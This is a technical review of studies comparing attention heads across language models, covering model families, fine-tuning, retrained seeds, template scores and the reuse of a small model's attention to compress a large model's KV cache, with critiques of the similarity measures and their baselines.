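Between families, similarity was higher under the Jensen–Shannon best-match measure than under CKA. Wu and colleagues infer that different models contain pairs of heads that behave alike, although the models' collections of heads differ as a whole. They had found the reverse for neurons, which rarely had a close counterpart in another model even though whole layers were fairly similar under CKA.

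Layers at equal relative depth also resembled each other under SVCCA, which showed up as a bright diagonal. The effect was clearest between the two GPT-2 models and weaker within the XLNet and BERT families. Under most of the other measures, strong similarity within each family hid any such pattern, possibly because SVCCA weights each blend equally, whereas CKA may mostly reflect a sink that the whole family shares at every depth.

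Some layers resembled layers at a different relative depth in another model family, so matching layers only by relative depth would have missed the resemblance. All the layers of GPT-2 resembled the bottom layers of BERT-large, though GPT-2 wasn't especially similar to XLNet. XLNet's lower layers resembled the higher layers of BERT-base and the middle layers of BERT-large. Wu and colleagues had seen something similar in hidden representations, and suspect that XLNet's training objective causes it.

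### Similar heads in different collections?

The claim that models have similar heads in different collections depends on the gap between the best-match score and CKA, and part of this gap may come from the formulas. In the worked example, the widely spread heads r and s are nearly identical by Jensen–Shannon divergence, but their Pearson correlation and CKA are both 0. The measures disagree here even without a maximum or a large sink.

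This probably isn't the whole explanation, since Wu and colleagues report mostly the same patterns with their other attention measures. One of these, the best-match score based on Pearson correlation, subtracts averages much as CKA does.

Another part of the gap may come from choosing the best match among 12 or 16 candidates. In *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Large Language Models*, Mu, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared heads in neighbouring layers of the same language model. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was about 0.2 for randomly paired heads, but it fell below 0.1 in most layers when they paired each head with the most similar one. Some of that drop must reflect real counterparts and some of it selection, but the figures don't show how much comes from each.

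Taking a maximum doesn't guarantee a high score. Wu and colleagues also took a maximum over hundreds of neurons, and similarity between models was still low. Two unrelated neurons have a correlation near zero over a large set of words, so even the best match among several hundred is low. Heads may score higher because sinks make even unrelated heads fairly similar, which raises the maximum.

Sink heads and taking the maximum over heads can together produce the reported gap. Suppose that all 12 heads of layer L are sink heads with identical attention. Layer M has one such head and 11 others that vary as much as it does but are uncorrelated with it and with each other. Every head of L has a perfect match in M, so the mean best-match score from L to M is 1, while the CKA is 1/√12, or about 0.29. The layers do contain similar heads in different collections, but the sink is the only attention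 pattern they share.

Matching from M to L would reveal this case, because the mean Pearson best-match score in that direction is only 1/12. The heatmaps show both directions, but Wu and colleagues do not discuss how the directions differ for attention.

The resemblance between GPT-2 and the bottom of BERT-large could also come from sinks. If BERT's opening marker stayed in first position during the comparison, the early heads that attend to it would resemble GPT-2 heads that attend to the first token. Wu and colleagues do not say whether they kept the special tokens. If they removed them, the resemblance could instead come from heads that spread their attention very widely. Clark and colleagues found such heads in BERT's lowest layers, typically with at most 10 per cent of their attention on any word. As with r and s, these heads can have a low divergence from other widely spread heads without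 following the same rule.

A baseline of untrained models would help to separate these explanations, at least for effects of design. Wu and colleagues provide one for hidden representations but not for attention. Their appendices include more attention heatmaps, but all are from trained models. The appendices also add a second set of test sentences, which they use only for neurons and representations.

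The missing baseline matters most when judging whether models in the same family have similar heads. Two GPT-2 heads that spread their attention evenly over every token available to them produce identical attention. If one of those heads is in BERT instead, the two differ. Halfway through a long sentence, the GPT-2 head attends only to the first half, while the BERT head attends to the whole sentence. The divergence at that point is 0.31 bit, even though neither head has learned anything. Causal masking alone can therefore make GPT-2's heads more similar to each other than to BERT's. Training data is another confounder, because only models in the same family learned from the same texts.

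Wu and colleagues are cautious about the attention scores. They found that these scores were mostly in line with those for neurons and representations, but harder to interpret because fine-grained patterns were less visible. They also mention doubts in the literature about whether attention weights reveal which words matter to a model, and leave it to others to work out what those doubts mean for their measures.

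### Before and after fine-tuning

Comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version is easier. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of one task, and the heads keep their positions, so one can compare each head with itself. Kovaleva and colleagues did this for BERT-base on seven language tasks. They computed the cosine similarity between each head's flattened attention matrices before and after fine-tuning, and averaged it over up to 1,000 examples per task. The last two layers changed most on every task except one, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing.

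Other papers found similar results with similar methods. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) reports that fine-tuning barely changed the lower layers' attention. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) repeats the test using only the part of the attention that contributes to the model's output, and again the last two layers changed most. The change therefore includes attention that affects the output. Per-head cosines are still used, for example in *DeformAr* (2025), which studies models fine-tuned to find names in Arabic and English text.

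Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and XLNet on four tasks and compared the fine-tuned models with the originals and with each other. The top layers again changed most. The bottom layers stayed similar even between models fine-tuned on different tasks.

Kovaleva and colleagues conclude that the last two layers encode the task-specific features responsible for the improved scores. Wu and colleagues complicate this conclusion with an experiment in which they froze six of BERT's layers at a time during fine-tuning. With the bottom six frozen, accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points on any task and rose on two of the four. With the top six frozen, it fell by 0.4 to 1.5 points. BERT could therefore learn these tasks nearly as well without changing the weights of the layers that normally change most. The attention in those layers may still have shifted, because the layers below them were free to change.

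The top layers may also change most for a reason unrelated to the task. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) found the same pattern in hidden representations and suggests that the training signal, which starts at the model's output, may weaken as it passes down through the layers. A reviewer made a similar point to Wu and colleagues, who agreed.

*All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) reports that attention weights stayed similar across several BERT models after fine-tuning. Distances between the weights were mostly around 0.0002 to 0.0004, while distances between hidden representations reached 0.12 in the deep layers. These two kinds of distance aren't on the same scale. In a text of 128 tokens the average attention weight is only 0.008, so differences between weights can be small even if heads attend to different tokens. The result therefore may not contradict the findings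 above.

In *Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between matching heads of BERT-large and again found the largest changes in the last layers. They then fine-tuned the model twice on the same data with different random seeds. On two large datasets, the resulting models agreed in the lower and middle layers but diverged in the last ones. On a small dataset of sentence pairs, the models diverged from the ninth layer onward. Some of the change in the top layers therefore depends on the seed rather than the task.

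The fine-tuning task also affects how similar the layers are. When Hao and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on different datasets, the lowest layers were still similar, but the higher layers diverged more as the datasets became less alike. The similarity in the lower layers may come from the pre-trained BERT that all of these models started from.

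## Retrained copies of one model: do the same heads come back?

Unlike the fine-tuned copies of BERT, retrained copies each start from different random weights. Bali and colleagues trained about 1,200 of them to find out whether a head in one copy has a close counterpart in another.

The models come in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of these have 2, 4 or 8 layers, with 8 or 16 heads per layer. Half of the 24 have the usual feed-forward blocks, which work on each position separately, and the other half have only attention. Bali and colleagues trained separate copies of each design with two optimisers, Adam and AdamW, which are rules for adjusting a model's weights during training. Each of the 24 configurations has 50 refits trained on 2 billion tokens. The other two configurations copy GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, and each has 5 refits trained on 9 billion tokens. Even the largest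 model has only 124 million parameters.

### The stability score

The main test set is 100 prompts that ChatGPT wrote to a specification. Each is the opening of a story, dialogue, recipe, contract or short program, and is 15 to 80 tokens long. One refit is the anchor, and each of its heads gets a score in four steps.

The first step compares head *i* of the anchor with head *j* in the same layer of another refit, *n*. On prompt *p*, it flattens both attention matrices, A and B, and takes their cosine:

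s_ij(n, p) = cosine(A_i(p), B_j(n, p))

The second step averages this over all P prompts:

s̄_ij(n) = (1/P) Σ_p s_ij(n, p)

The third keeps the best match among the heads of that layer:

b_i(n) = max_j s̄_ij(n)

The fourth averages the best matches over the N − 1 other refits, which gives the head's stability:

S_i = (1/(N − 1)) Σ_n b_i(n)

With 8 heads per layer and 50 refits, each anchor head has 8 × 49 = 392 averaged similarities, and its stability is the mean of the 49 best.

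The last average can give the same stability to a head that came back in only one refit and a head that came back roughly in both. For example, a head whose best matches in two refits score 0.95 and 0.45 has a stability of 0.70, and so does a head that scores 0.70 in both. For one configuration, Bali and colleagues also plot each head's score for each refit separately, which would distinguish these cases.

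### The dip in the middle layers

In the configuration with 8 layers of 8 heads and feed-forward blocks, trained with Adam, mean head stability is 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. It rises again towards the last layers. In the other 8-layer and 12-layer configurations, the least stable layer is also around the middle, at a relative depth between 0.4 and 0.8.

Middle heads coming back in a different layer can explain little of the dip. The search across all layers would have found these heads, but it raised scores only slightly and the dip remained, even though each head had 64 candidates instead of 8.

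Most of the best matches came from the same layer or a nearby one, but those for heads in the middle layers were more spread out. This spread is hard to interpret because chance partly decides which candidate scores highest when none matches well. The best matches would therefore be scattered even if these heads had no real counterparts.

Bali and colleagues also compared heads by their outputs. For each head, they measured the distance between its outputs on every pair of prompts, then drew a map that places heads with similar sets of distances close together. Heads from models of different depths grouped by relative depth, which supports matching layers by relative depth. However, the distances depend on the size of a head's outputs, so if outputs grow from layer to layer, size alone could produce the same grouping.

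They also report that deeper models diverge more, because the gap between the most and least stable layers widens with depth. Some widening would occur anyway, since a larger set of numbers tends to have a wider range. If layer scores were independent draws from one bell curve, the expected gap would be 1.1 standard deviations for 2 layers, 2.8 for 8 and 3.3 for 12. Better evidence that depth matters is that the least stable layer appears in a consistent position, because with random draws every layer would be equally likely to score lowest.

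### Is 0.70 high or low?

Bali and colleagues report no baseline from shuffled documents or untrained models, so we don't know what two unrelated heads would score. That score could be high, because their software adds a start marker to each text by default, and both heads may use it as an attention sink.

The closest thing to a baseline is a comparison they present as a separate result, in which they used the same cosine to compare each head with the other heads in its own layer of the same model. Heads in early and late layers were similar to the others in their layer, while those in middle layers were the most distinctive. The most stable layers are therefore also the ones where nearly any candidate head would match.

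High stability is weaker evidence that a particular head has come back when the heads in its layer already resemble each other. If a head in layer 1 has a cosine of 0.97 with its neighbour and 0.98 with its best match in a retrained copy, the copy has reproduced the layer's general way of attending, but there is little sign that it has reproduced that particular head. A middle-layer head with a cosine of 0.3 with its neighbours and 0.70 with its best match offers better evidence of a specific counterpart.

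The ranking of layers, which is the paper's main result, needs a separate baseline for each layer, because calibration could reverse it. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for an early layer and 0.3 for a middle layer. Under the calibration formula of Gröger and colleagues, a raw score of 0.95 in the early layer becomes 0.5, while 0.70 in the middle layer becomes 0.57, making the middle layer the more stable of the two. These thresholds are made up, and the real ones may be nothing like them. A raw score of almost exactly 1 would stay high under most corrections.

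### Longer prompts

Stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words. Bali and colleagues wrote 20 prompts of 50 words with ChatGPT's help, then cut them to 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 words. They attribute the fall to more varied interactions between tokens in longer prompts, but the 2/n example suggests that some of the fall must come from causal masking.

A simple model gives an idea of the size. Suppose each head puts all its weight on one token. At a share *m* of positions, a head and its counterpart follow the same rule, and at the others each picks an available token at random. At position *i* there are *i* tokens to choose from, so random picks agree with probability 1/i. The expected cosine for a text of *n* tokens is

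m + (1 − m) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / n

The table gives the result for heads with nothing in common and for heads that share a rule at 60 per cent of positions.

| Tokens | m = 0 | m = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.64 |

The score in the last column drops by about 0.15 even though the heads are equally alike throughout. The drop is only 0.02 for heads that share a rule at 95 per cent of positions. Masking would therefore lower scores most in the middle layers, where Bali and colleagues see the strongest effect of length.

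Three quarters of the drop in the last column happens before 20 tokens. A steep decline between 30 and 50 tokens would therefore need another explanation, such as heads that behave alike on short phrases but differently on longer text. The model gives only a rough estimate of the effect's size, because real heads spread their attention weight and real prompts have more tokens than words. Running the same refits on different prompts of equal length would measure the effect properly.

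### Query weights and AdamW

Layers with larger query matrices tended to be less stable. Bali and colleagues correlated the two quantities across the layers of each configuration. The correlation was negative in all 18 configurations with more than two layers, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96. The two-layer models aren't informative here, because a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1.

Larger queries could lower the cosine without making heads any less alike in which tokens they score highest. Multiplying a head's queries by a number greater than 1 multiplies its attention scores by the same number, which concentrates its attention. For the two heads with opposite scores in the worked example, (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1, 0, 0), multiplying the scores by 20 lowers the cosine from 0.99 to 0.07. Smaller keys can cancel the effect of larger queries.

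The same concern applies to the comparison of optimisers. AdamW pulls all weights slightly towards zero at every step (weight decay), and Bali and colleagues ran Adam without weight decay. AdamW clearly raised stability in all the attention-only models and in the 8-layer and 12-layer models with feed-forward blocks, but made little difference in the 2-layer and 4-layer models with feed-forward blocks. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was nearly the same under both optimisers.

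Weight decay may make retrained copies more likely to learn the same heads. It may also shrink queries and keys, which would spread attention more evenly and raise the cosine similarity between any two heads, even unrelated ones. Bali and colleagues confirm that AdamW makes heads' outputs smaller, but that doesn't show how concentrated their attention is. One could measure how widely heads attend under each optimiser, or compute a baseline similarity for each.

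According to the training settings, the 12-layer AdamW runs used twice the learning rate of the 12-layer Adam runs, so either the optimizer or the learning rate could have raised stability. The smaller models used the same learning rate for both optimizers.

### The residual stream

Retrained copies of a model predict text about equally well even when their heads differ, which led Bali and colleagues to ask whether the residual stream is more stable than the heads that write to it. They report that it is in every configuration. But they scored the residual stream with CKA and the heads with best-match cosine, and a higher CKA than cosine doesn't show that the residual stream is more stable.

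Unlike the cosine between heads, CKA ignores rotations, so some of the gap might have disappeared if Bali and colleagues had applied CKA to the attention as well.

CKA's upward bias could also be large for the residual stream, though it is a smaller problem for attention heads. For two unrelated tables of pure noise with *p* columns and *n* rows, linear CKA is roughly p / (p + n). The residual stream in the smaller models has 512 columns. If each of the 100 prompts is a row, the CKA of pure noise is about 0.84. If each of 4,000 tokens is a row, it is about 0.11. Bali and colleagues do not specify whether they used prompts or tokens as rows. Their version of CKA uses distances between inputs, but it should behave similarly on noise. The bias is smaller for real activity, which varies mostly along a few directions.

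Even a well-calibrated comparison would favour the residual stream, because it starts as an encoding of each position's token. Two retrained copies given the word "cat" both carry information about "cat" through their layers, whether or not any of their heads match. The conclusion may still be right. McCann's finding that a rotation nearly aligns the activity of different copies of Pythia-70m supports it, and doesn't depend on comparing two kinds of score.

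### Removing the unstable heads

The failure of some heads to come back would matter less if those heads did nothing important. To test this, Bali and colleagues set the output of one anchor head at a time to zero and measured how much perplexity rose. Within each layer, they correlated this rise with the heads' stability. The correlations were small and noisy but became more negative with depth, so in later layers, removing a less stable head tended to raise perplexity more than removing a more stable one.

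Bali and colleagues conclude that the components a model most depends on may be the hardest to find again in a retrained copy. In their lay summary for the machine learning conference ICML, they are more cautious and say that unstable heads are relatively more important "in some deeper layers". The caution seems justified. With 8 heads in a layer, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 in either direction to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and with 16 heads it must exceed 0.50. Small correlations in single layers are therefore weak evidence, and the conclusion depends on the trend across layers.

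Attention sinks could also produce this trend. A head that puts nearly all its attention on the first token will almost perfectly match any other such head in a retrained copy, so it counts as stable. It also usually adds very little to the residual stream, so removing it does little harm. Heads that attend to the content of the text are harder to match, and removing them does more harm. Stability and importance would then be negatively correlated even if each of these heads had a counterpart in the other copy with the same function. Repeating the analysis with the first token left out and the other weights rescaled would help rule this out.

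### Looking for a known kind of head

Instead of looking for whichever head is most similar, one can define a kind of head in advance and check where it turns up. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, does this for heads that attend to the previous token. The study is part of a broader argument about what it means for two models to have the same mechanism. Trott proposes five axes of correspondence, along which mechanisms in different models might agree:

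- Function: the components do the same job. In an essay on the same work, Trott (2025), in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, gives the example that removing them changes both models' behaviour in similar ways.
- Position: they sit at the same layer or the same relative depth.
- Development: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Relations: they interact with other components in the same way, for example by reading what a previous-token head has written.
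- Configuration: they occupy corresponding regions of the space of possible weights.

Only function is strictly necessary, in Trott's view, but agreement on the other axes adds confidence.

For a text of *n* tokens, the previous-token score of a head is the average weight that each position gives to the one before it:

R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{i=2…n} A(i, i−1)

where A(i, i−1) is the weight from position *i* to position *i* − 1. Trott applied it to nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten English stories. At 16 points in training, he recorded the highest score that any head in the model reached.

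Strong previous-token attention emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. A single curve that depends only on the training step accounted for 95 per cent of the variation across all 36 models. The curves of two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, and curves from models of different sizes had an average correlation of 0.95.

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two curves that start low, rise at about the same time and then level off will correlate strongly. Most of the 16 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 steps, and the gaps between them widen as training goes on, so onsets a few hundred steps apart can look simultaneous. Even so, the scores rose at roughly the same time across seeds, when they could have risen at step 100 in one and step 10,000 in another.

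Larger models developed previous-token attention slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached higher peaks. The higher peaks may partly reflect the number of heads, since the highest score is taken from 384 heads in Pythia-410M but only 24 in Pythia-14M.

Location was much less regular. The strongest previous-token heads of Pythia-14M appeared in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers but little consistency otherwise. The location results also changed when Trott divided a head's previous-token attention by its attention to the current token, while the timing results stayed the same.

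Tigges and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, had already reported something similar for components that support particular tasks. Those components emerged after similar numbers of tokens in models of different sizes, though the heads performing a given function could change as training continued.

### When the template fits the wrong head

A template score describes how a head attends on the test texts, but different rules can produce the same attention. Rivière and Trott (2025) encountered this problem in *Start Making Sense(s)* when they searched for heads that help settle the meaning of ambiguous words. For example, "lamb" means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They scored each head by its attention from the ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning. One head in layer 3 of Pythia-14M gave that word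 0.76 of its attention, 3.7 standard deviations above the average head.

In all of these sentences, however, the informative word comes directly before the noun. Rivière and Trott therefore inserted a filler, as in "friendly sort of lamb". The head now attended mainly to "of", so it was mostly a previous-token head. A second head in the same layer kept attending to the informative word. The original sentences would also have misled a pairwise comparison, since a previous-token head and a head that finds informative words both attend to "friendly" in "friendly lamb".

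Rivière and Trott also tested whether these two heads matter. They replaced the heads' query and key matrices with zeros, which makes every attention score zero and spreads the attention evenly, and left the value and output matrices intact. They measured how well the model's internal representations predicted people's judgements of whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Changing the two heads worsened these predictions more than changing two other heads in the same layer, a useful comparison because any change to that layer might have done some damage. In Pythia-410M, the equivalent effect was about thirty times smaller, possibly because several heads do similar work.

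In the nine seeds of Pythia-14M, the head that attended most to the informative word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. The largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, whichever layer the head was in. A stability score that searches only the same layer would count such a head as missing from about half of the retrained copies, even if it always came back.

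### Templates and pairwise similarity

A template score describes one head at a time, so heads don't need to be paired. Comparing BERT-base with BERT-large takes 528 template scores instead of 55,296 similarities. The score also means the same thing in models of any depth.

The baseline for the previous-token score is also easy to calculate. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 0.32 on a text of 5 tokens and 0.14 on one of 20. A head that always attends to the first token scores 0.25 and 0.05 at those lengths, because the first token is also the previous token at position 2. These baselines depend on text length, as the cosine between matrices does, but one can calculate and subtract them without running a model.

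The main disadvantage of templates is that they find only the patterns someone thought to look for. Kovaleva and colleagues' simple templates left many of BERT's attention matrices unexplained. The middle heads in the refits of Bali and colleagues, which resemble their neighbours least, may be the ones nobody has a template for. Pairwise similarity can show that such a head has a counterpart before anyone knows what the head does.

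A template also ignores attention outside the pattern it measures. Suppose two heads each give 0.6 of their attention to the previous token, but one gives the remaining 0.4 to the first token and the other gives it to the current token. Their previous-token scores are equal, but the cosine similarity of their attention vectors is only 0.69. Whether they count as the same kind of head depends on whether that 0.4 has any effect.

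Labels based on templates can change with the texts used to assign them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) assigns roles to heads by their attention to the previous token, to the first token and to an earlier occurrence of the current token. When the test inputs were redrawn, 77 to 87 per cent of the heads kept their label. Some of the differences between retrained copies will therefore come from the choice of texts, and repeating the measurement on one model with new texts shows how many.

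Trott's regular timing is compatible with the unstable middle layers that Bali and colleagues found, because Trott records only the highest score in each model. One strong previous-token head in every seed is enough to produce his result, and the other 23 heads of Pythia-14M could differ completely between seeds without affecting his curves. Layer averages of stability include every head, even those of no known kind. Computing both scores on the same retrained models would show whether the heads that fit a template are also the ones that come back.

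## Small and large models of one family: predicting one model's attention from another's

Developers usually release language models in several sizes, trained in much the same way. If the heads of a small model resemble those of a large one, the small model's attention could replace part of the large model's computation. Making this substitution is a practical test of a similarity score, because badly matched attention should make the large model worse.

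The main saving is memory. When a model generates text, it stores the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the length of the text and can exceed the memory of a single graphics card.

### Replacing attention matrices

Zhao, Li and Zhao (2025), in *IAM*, replace attention matrices in Alibaba's Qwen2-72B with matrices from Qwen2-0.5B or Qwen2-7B (the numbers are billions of parameters). Both models read the prompt, and each head *i* of the large model is matched to the small model's head with the highest cosine similarity:

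f(i) = argmax_j cosine(A_i, A′_j)

In the layers chosen for replacement, head *i* then uses the matrix of head f(i) instead of its own. These layers no longer need queries or keys, so they store only values. The matching uses 20 to 100 tokens of text.

Several heads in the large model can match the same head in the small one, so the models don't need equal numbers of heads. Zhao and colleagues count 5,120 heads in Qwen2-72B and 360 in Qwen2-0.5B. One of the small model's heads was the usual match for more than 1,200 of the large model's heads. The researchers take this as a sign of redundancy in the large model, but it would also happen if many of the large model's heads were sink heads and one head in the small model had an especially strong sink.

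Replacing the attention in the second half of Qwen2-72B's layers with attention from Qwen2-0.5B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.5 to 13.2. Using Qwen2-7B instead raised it to 11.2. Zhao and colleagues report almost no loss on benchmarks with 30 per cent of layers replaced, but they first trained the small model to work better inside the frozen large one, so the benchmark results don't depend only on the models' existing similarity. It is unclear how much this training helped, because their text implies that it lowered perplexity from 11.99 to 10.32 at 50 per cent replacement, while the labels in their table show the reverse. Replacing half the layers cut the memory for the KV cache by about 22 per cent and sped up text generation by about 10 per cent.

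How much accuracy falls depends heavily on which layers are replaced. When eight layers were replaced at a time, accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, was 57 per cent with the first eight replaced and 83 per cent with layers 64 to 72 replaced. Similarity does not explain this difference, since replacing the most similar layers did more harm than replacing the last ones. Apart from the first two layers, the closest matches were in the first half of the model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that errors made in early layers build up through the later ones.

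Matching heads by Pearson correlation raised perplexity to 145 with Qwen2-0.5B and 216 with Qwen2-7B. Pearson correlation is cosine similarity after subtracting each head's average weight, which is the same for all heads on a given text because each row of an attention matrix sums to one. For 100 tokens, the subtraction takes about 2 off the dot product and off each squared length. The squared lengths are at least 5.2 and approach 100 for heads with concentrated attention. The two measures should therefore select mostly the same heads, and an error in the experiment seems more likely than a flaw in Pearson correlation.

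### Which matrices the reported similarities compare

Zhao and colleagues report a mean cosine of 0.954 between Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-72B. They compared individual matrices, found the most similar one for each head, and averaged these best-match scores. They averaged matrices only for an illustration, which combines all layers and heads of each model into one picture.

Each large head had 784 candidates in Qwen2-7B, and there is no baseline. Strong sinks alone could produce a score of this size.

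Between Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen2-72B, the mean was only 0.568. These models split text differently, so Zhao and colleagues aligned their tokens by longest common subsequence, the longest list of tokens that appears in both versions of the text in the same order, with gaps allowed. In the earlier example, where only one model splits "interpret", the models share only the tokens "They" and "dreams". Keeping only these tokens shortens the row for "dreams" from (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.2). This discards half of the attention, which merging the pieces of "interpret" would have kept.

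The alignment can also discard an attention sink. Suppose a Llama head gives 0.8 of its attention to the marker that opens the text and spreads the rest evenly over 20 words. A Qwen head gets the same text without a marker, gives 0.8 to the first word and spreads the rest evenly over the other 19. Both heads follow the same rule, but once the alignment drops the marker, the cosine of their remaining weights is only 0.28. Zhao and colleagues don't say whether Llama's input had its usual marker. Their small Llama model is also much smaller than Qwen2-7B. The drop from 0.954 to 0.568 could come from the change of family, the alignment, the size of the small model or a mixture.

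### Choosing which tokens to keep

A small model can also help decide which tokens a large model keeps in its cache. Many methods add up the attention each token has received so far and delete the tokens with the lowest totals, but later text may make a deleted token important again. *SmallKV* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first author as *IAM*, measured this problem in Qwen2-7B. It compared the tokens kept after two rounds of deletion with those the full cache would have favoured, and found a Jaccard similarity (the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either) of only 0.55 to 0.77.

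Their remedy is to keep the small model's cache complete and let it guide the large one. For a head with attention matrix A, the accumulated attention of token *v* is the sum of its column:

s(v) = Σ_u A(u, v)

Each head in the large model is matched to the head in the small model whose highest-scoring tokens overlap most with its own. The large model then keeps keys and values for the tokens that the matched head ranks highest. For tokens ranked in the middle, it keeps only the values and uses the matched head's attention weights, and it ignores the lowest-ranked tokens.

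When Qwen2-0.5B guided Qwen2-7B and the larger model's cache was cut to 10 per cent of its full size, the average score on questions about single long documents was 37.2, compared with 39.0 for the full cache. H2O, a method that relies on the large model's own accumulated attention, scored 26.0. This comparison leaves out the small model's cache, which is about a fifth the size of the large model's full cache. In a test on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, *SmallKV* compressed the small model's cache too, which brought total memory close to H2O's. *SmallKV* was still more accurate, scoring 44 per cent to H2O's 38.

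After matching, the accumulated attention of heads in these two models had a mean cosine of 0.947 on Wikipedia text. About 78 per cent of the individual cosines were above 0.9, and only 0.02 per cent were below 0.5. But accumulated attention doesn't record which position attended to a token, and this can make different heads look alike. For example, in a text of 100 tokens, a head that always attends to the previous token and one that spreads its attention evenly over the current and earlier tokens have a cosine of 0.23 between their full matrices, but 0.75 between their accumulated attention. The previous-token head gives nearly every token a total of 1, while the other head's totals fall gradually from 5.2 for the first token to 0.01 for the last.

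For a wider set of comparisons, *SmallKV* removes the first few tokens, because sinks would otherwise push similarities up to about 0.99. Some of the results are:

| Small model | Large model | Test texts | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | Qwen2-7B | BBH | 0.85 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Qwen2-7B | MMLU | 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-72B | BBH | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-14B | BBH | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | BBH | 0.86 |
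| Llama 3.2-1B | Llama 3.1-8B | BBH | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen2-7B | BBH | 0.56 |

The gap between families remains without the sinks, which makes this better evidence than the 0.568 in *IAM*, though there are still some doubts. Removing the first token barely lowers the similarity computed by adding up each token's attention, from 0.75 to 0.74 in the example above. Changing the texts moves the score for one pair of models from 0.85 to 0.98. *SmallKV* also doesn't explain how it aligned Llama's tokens with Qwen's, or whether its figures are averages over matched heads. In a separate plot, it adds up the attention of all heads before comparing models, which gives 0.96 within Qwen2 and 0.69 between Qwen2 and Llama.

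The mean similarity is also a poor predictor of how useful a small model is. Replacing Qwen2.5-0.5B with Qwen2.5-7B as the guide for Qwen2.5-14B raised the similarity only from 0.83 to 0.86, but it raised the BBH score by 84 per cent with a cache of 5 per cent.

### Learning the match instead

*ProxyKV* (Li, Lou and Li, 2026) pairs layers of the two models by relative depth. It trains a network of about 15 million parameters to predict the large model's token scores from the accumulated attention of all heads in the paired small-model layer, rather than matching each head to a single counterpart. The target scores come from KVZip, which has the large model reconstruct its input and records which tokens it attends to. KVZip is accurate but needs a second pass through the large model.

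Across three pairs of models, each pair from one family, the learned predictions kept about 98.7 per cent of KVZip's average accuracy. A fixed matching adapted from *IAM* did worse, especially when Qwen3-4B predicted for Qwen3-32B. With a tenth of the cache, the fixed matching's score fell to zero on three long-text tasks.

The token scores of a head in the large model may thus be predictable from a whole layer of the small model's heads, even if no single one matches it well. But the comparison is an imperfect test of one-to-one matching. Li and colleagues describe their fixed version as matching layer to layer, whereas *IAM* lets a head match any head in the small model. Li and colleagues' network also processes the sequence of tokens and learns from KVZip's scores, so it could pick up regularities that the small model's heads don't share with the large model's.

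### What a successful substitution proves

In all three methods, the large model keeps its own value and output matrices, and the small model only affects where the large model attends. A successful substitution therefore can't show that two matched heads copy the same content. In *IAM*, more than 1,200 heads in the large model usually took their attention from one head in the small model, but each still passed on its own content.

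Choosing tokens is also more forgiving than reproducing a head's attention. Suppose the deleted tokens had a total weight of ε and the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to one. The head's output then changes by

ε · (v̄_kept − v̄_deleted)

where v̄ is the weighted average of the value vectors in each group. If ε is small, the change is small unless the deleted tokens have large value vectors. *ForesightKV* (2026) likewise bases its choice of tokens on the attention weight that deletion would remove. A small model only has to find the few tokens that receive most of the weight, and it can be wrong about how the weight is divided among them.

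A token with a small attention weight can still have a large effect on the output if its value vector is large. In the earlier "The cat sat" example, "sat" had the smallest weight, 0.09, but deleting it changes the output from about (1.0, 0.8) to (0.7, 0.5). For this reason, *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) scores tokens by their effect on the head's output, taking into account the values and the output matrix.

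Such a substitution can also work between heads that aren't counterparts. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *ProxyAttn*, studied heads within Llama 3.1-8B on texts of 8,000 tokens. Beyond the first layer, the heads gave the most attention to largely the same tokens and differed mainly in how many they attended to. Wang and colleagues then averaged the queries and keys of all 32 heads in a layer and used the resulting head to choose which parts of the text each real head should process. With about 69 per cent of the attention computation skipped, the model scored 90.2 on a long-text benchmark, compared with 89.5 for full attention.

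If one averaged head can choose tokens for 32 different heads, a small model's head can probably choose them too without being the counterpart of any of them. The results support using a small model's scores to choose which tokens to keep and, in some layers, reusing its attention weights, but they don't show that matched heads perform the same function. A useful control would replace the attention of each of the large model's heads with that of a random head from the small model at the same relative depth.

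### Recognising models derived from another

Attention can also be evidence that one model was built from another. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 60 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a sentence saying that parallel lines "never" or "always" intersect. For each head, it subtracts one prompt's attention matrix from the other's and keeps the three largest singular values of the difference. These values measure how strongly the attention changed but don't identify which tokens it moved to or from.

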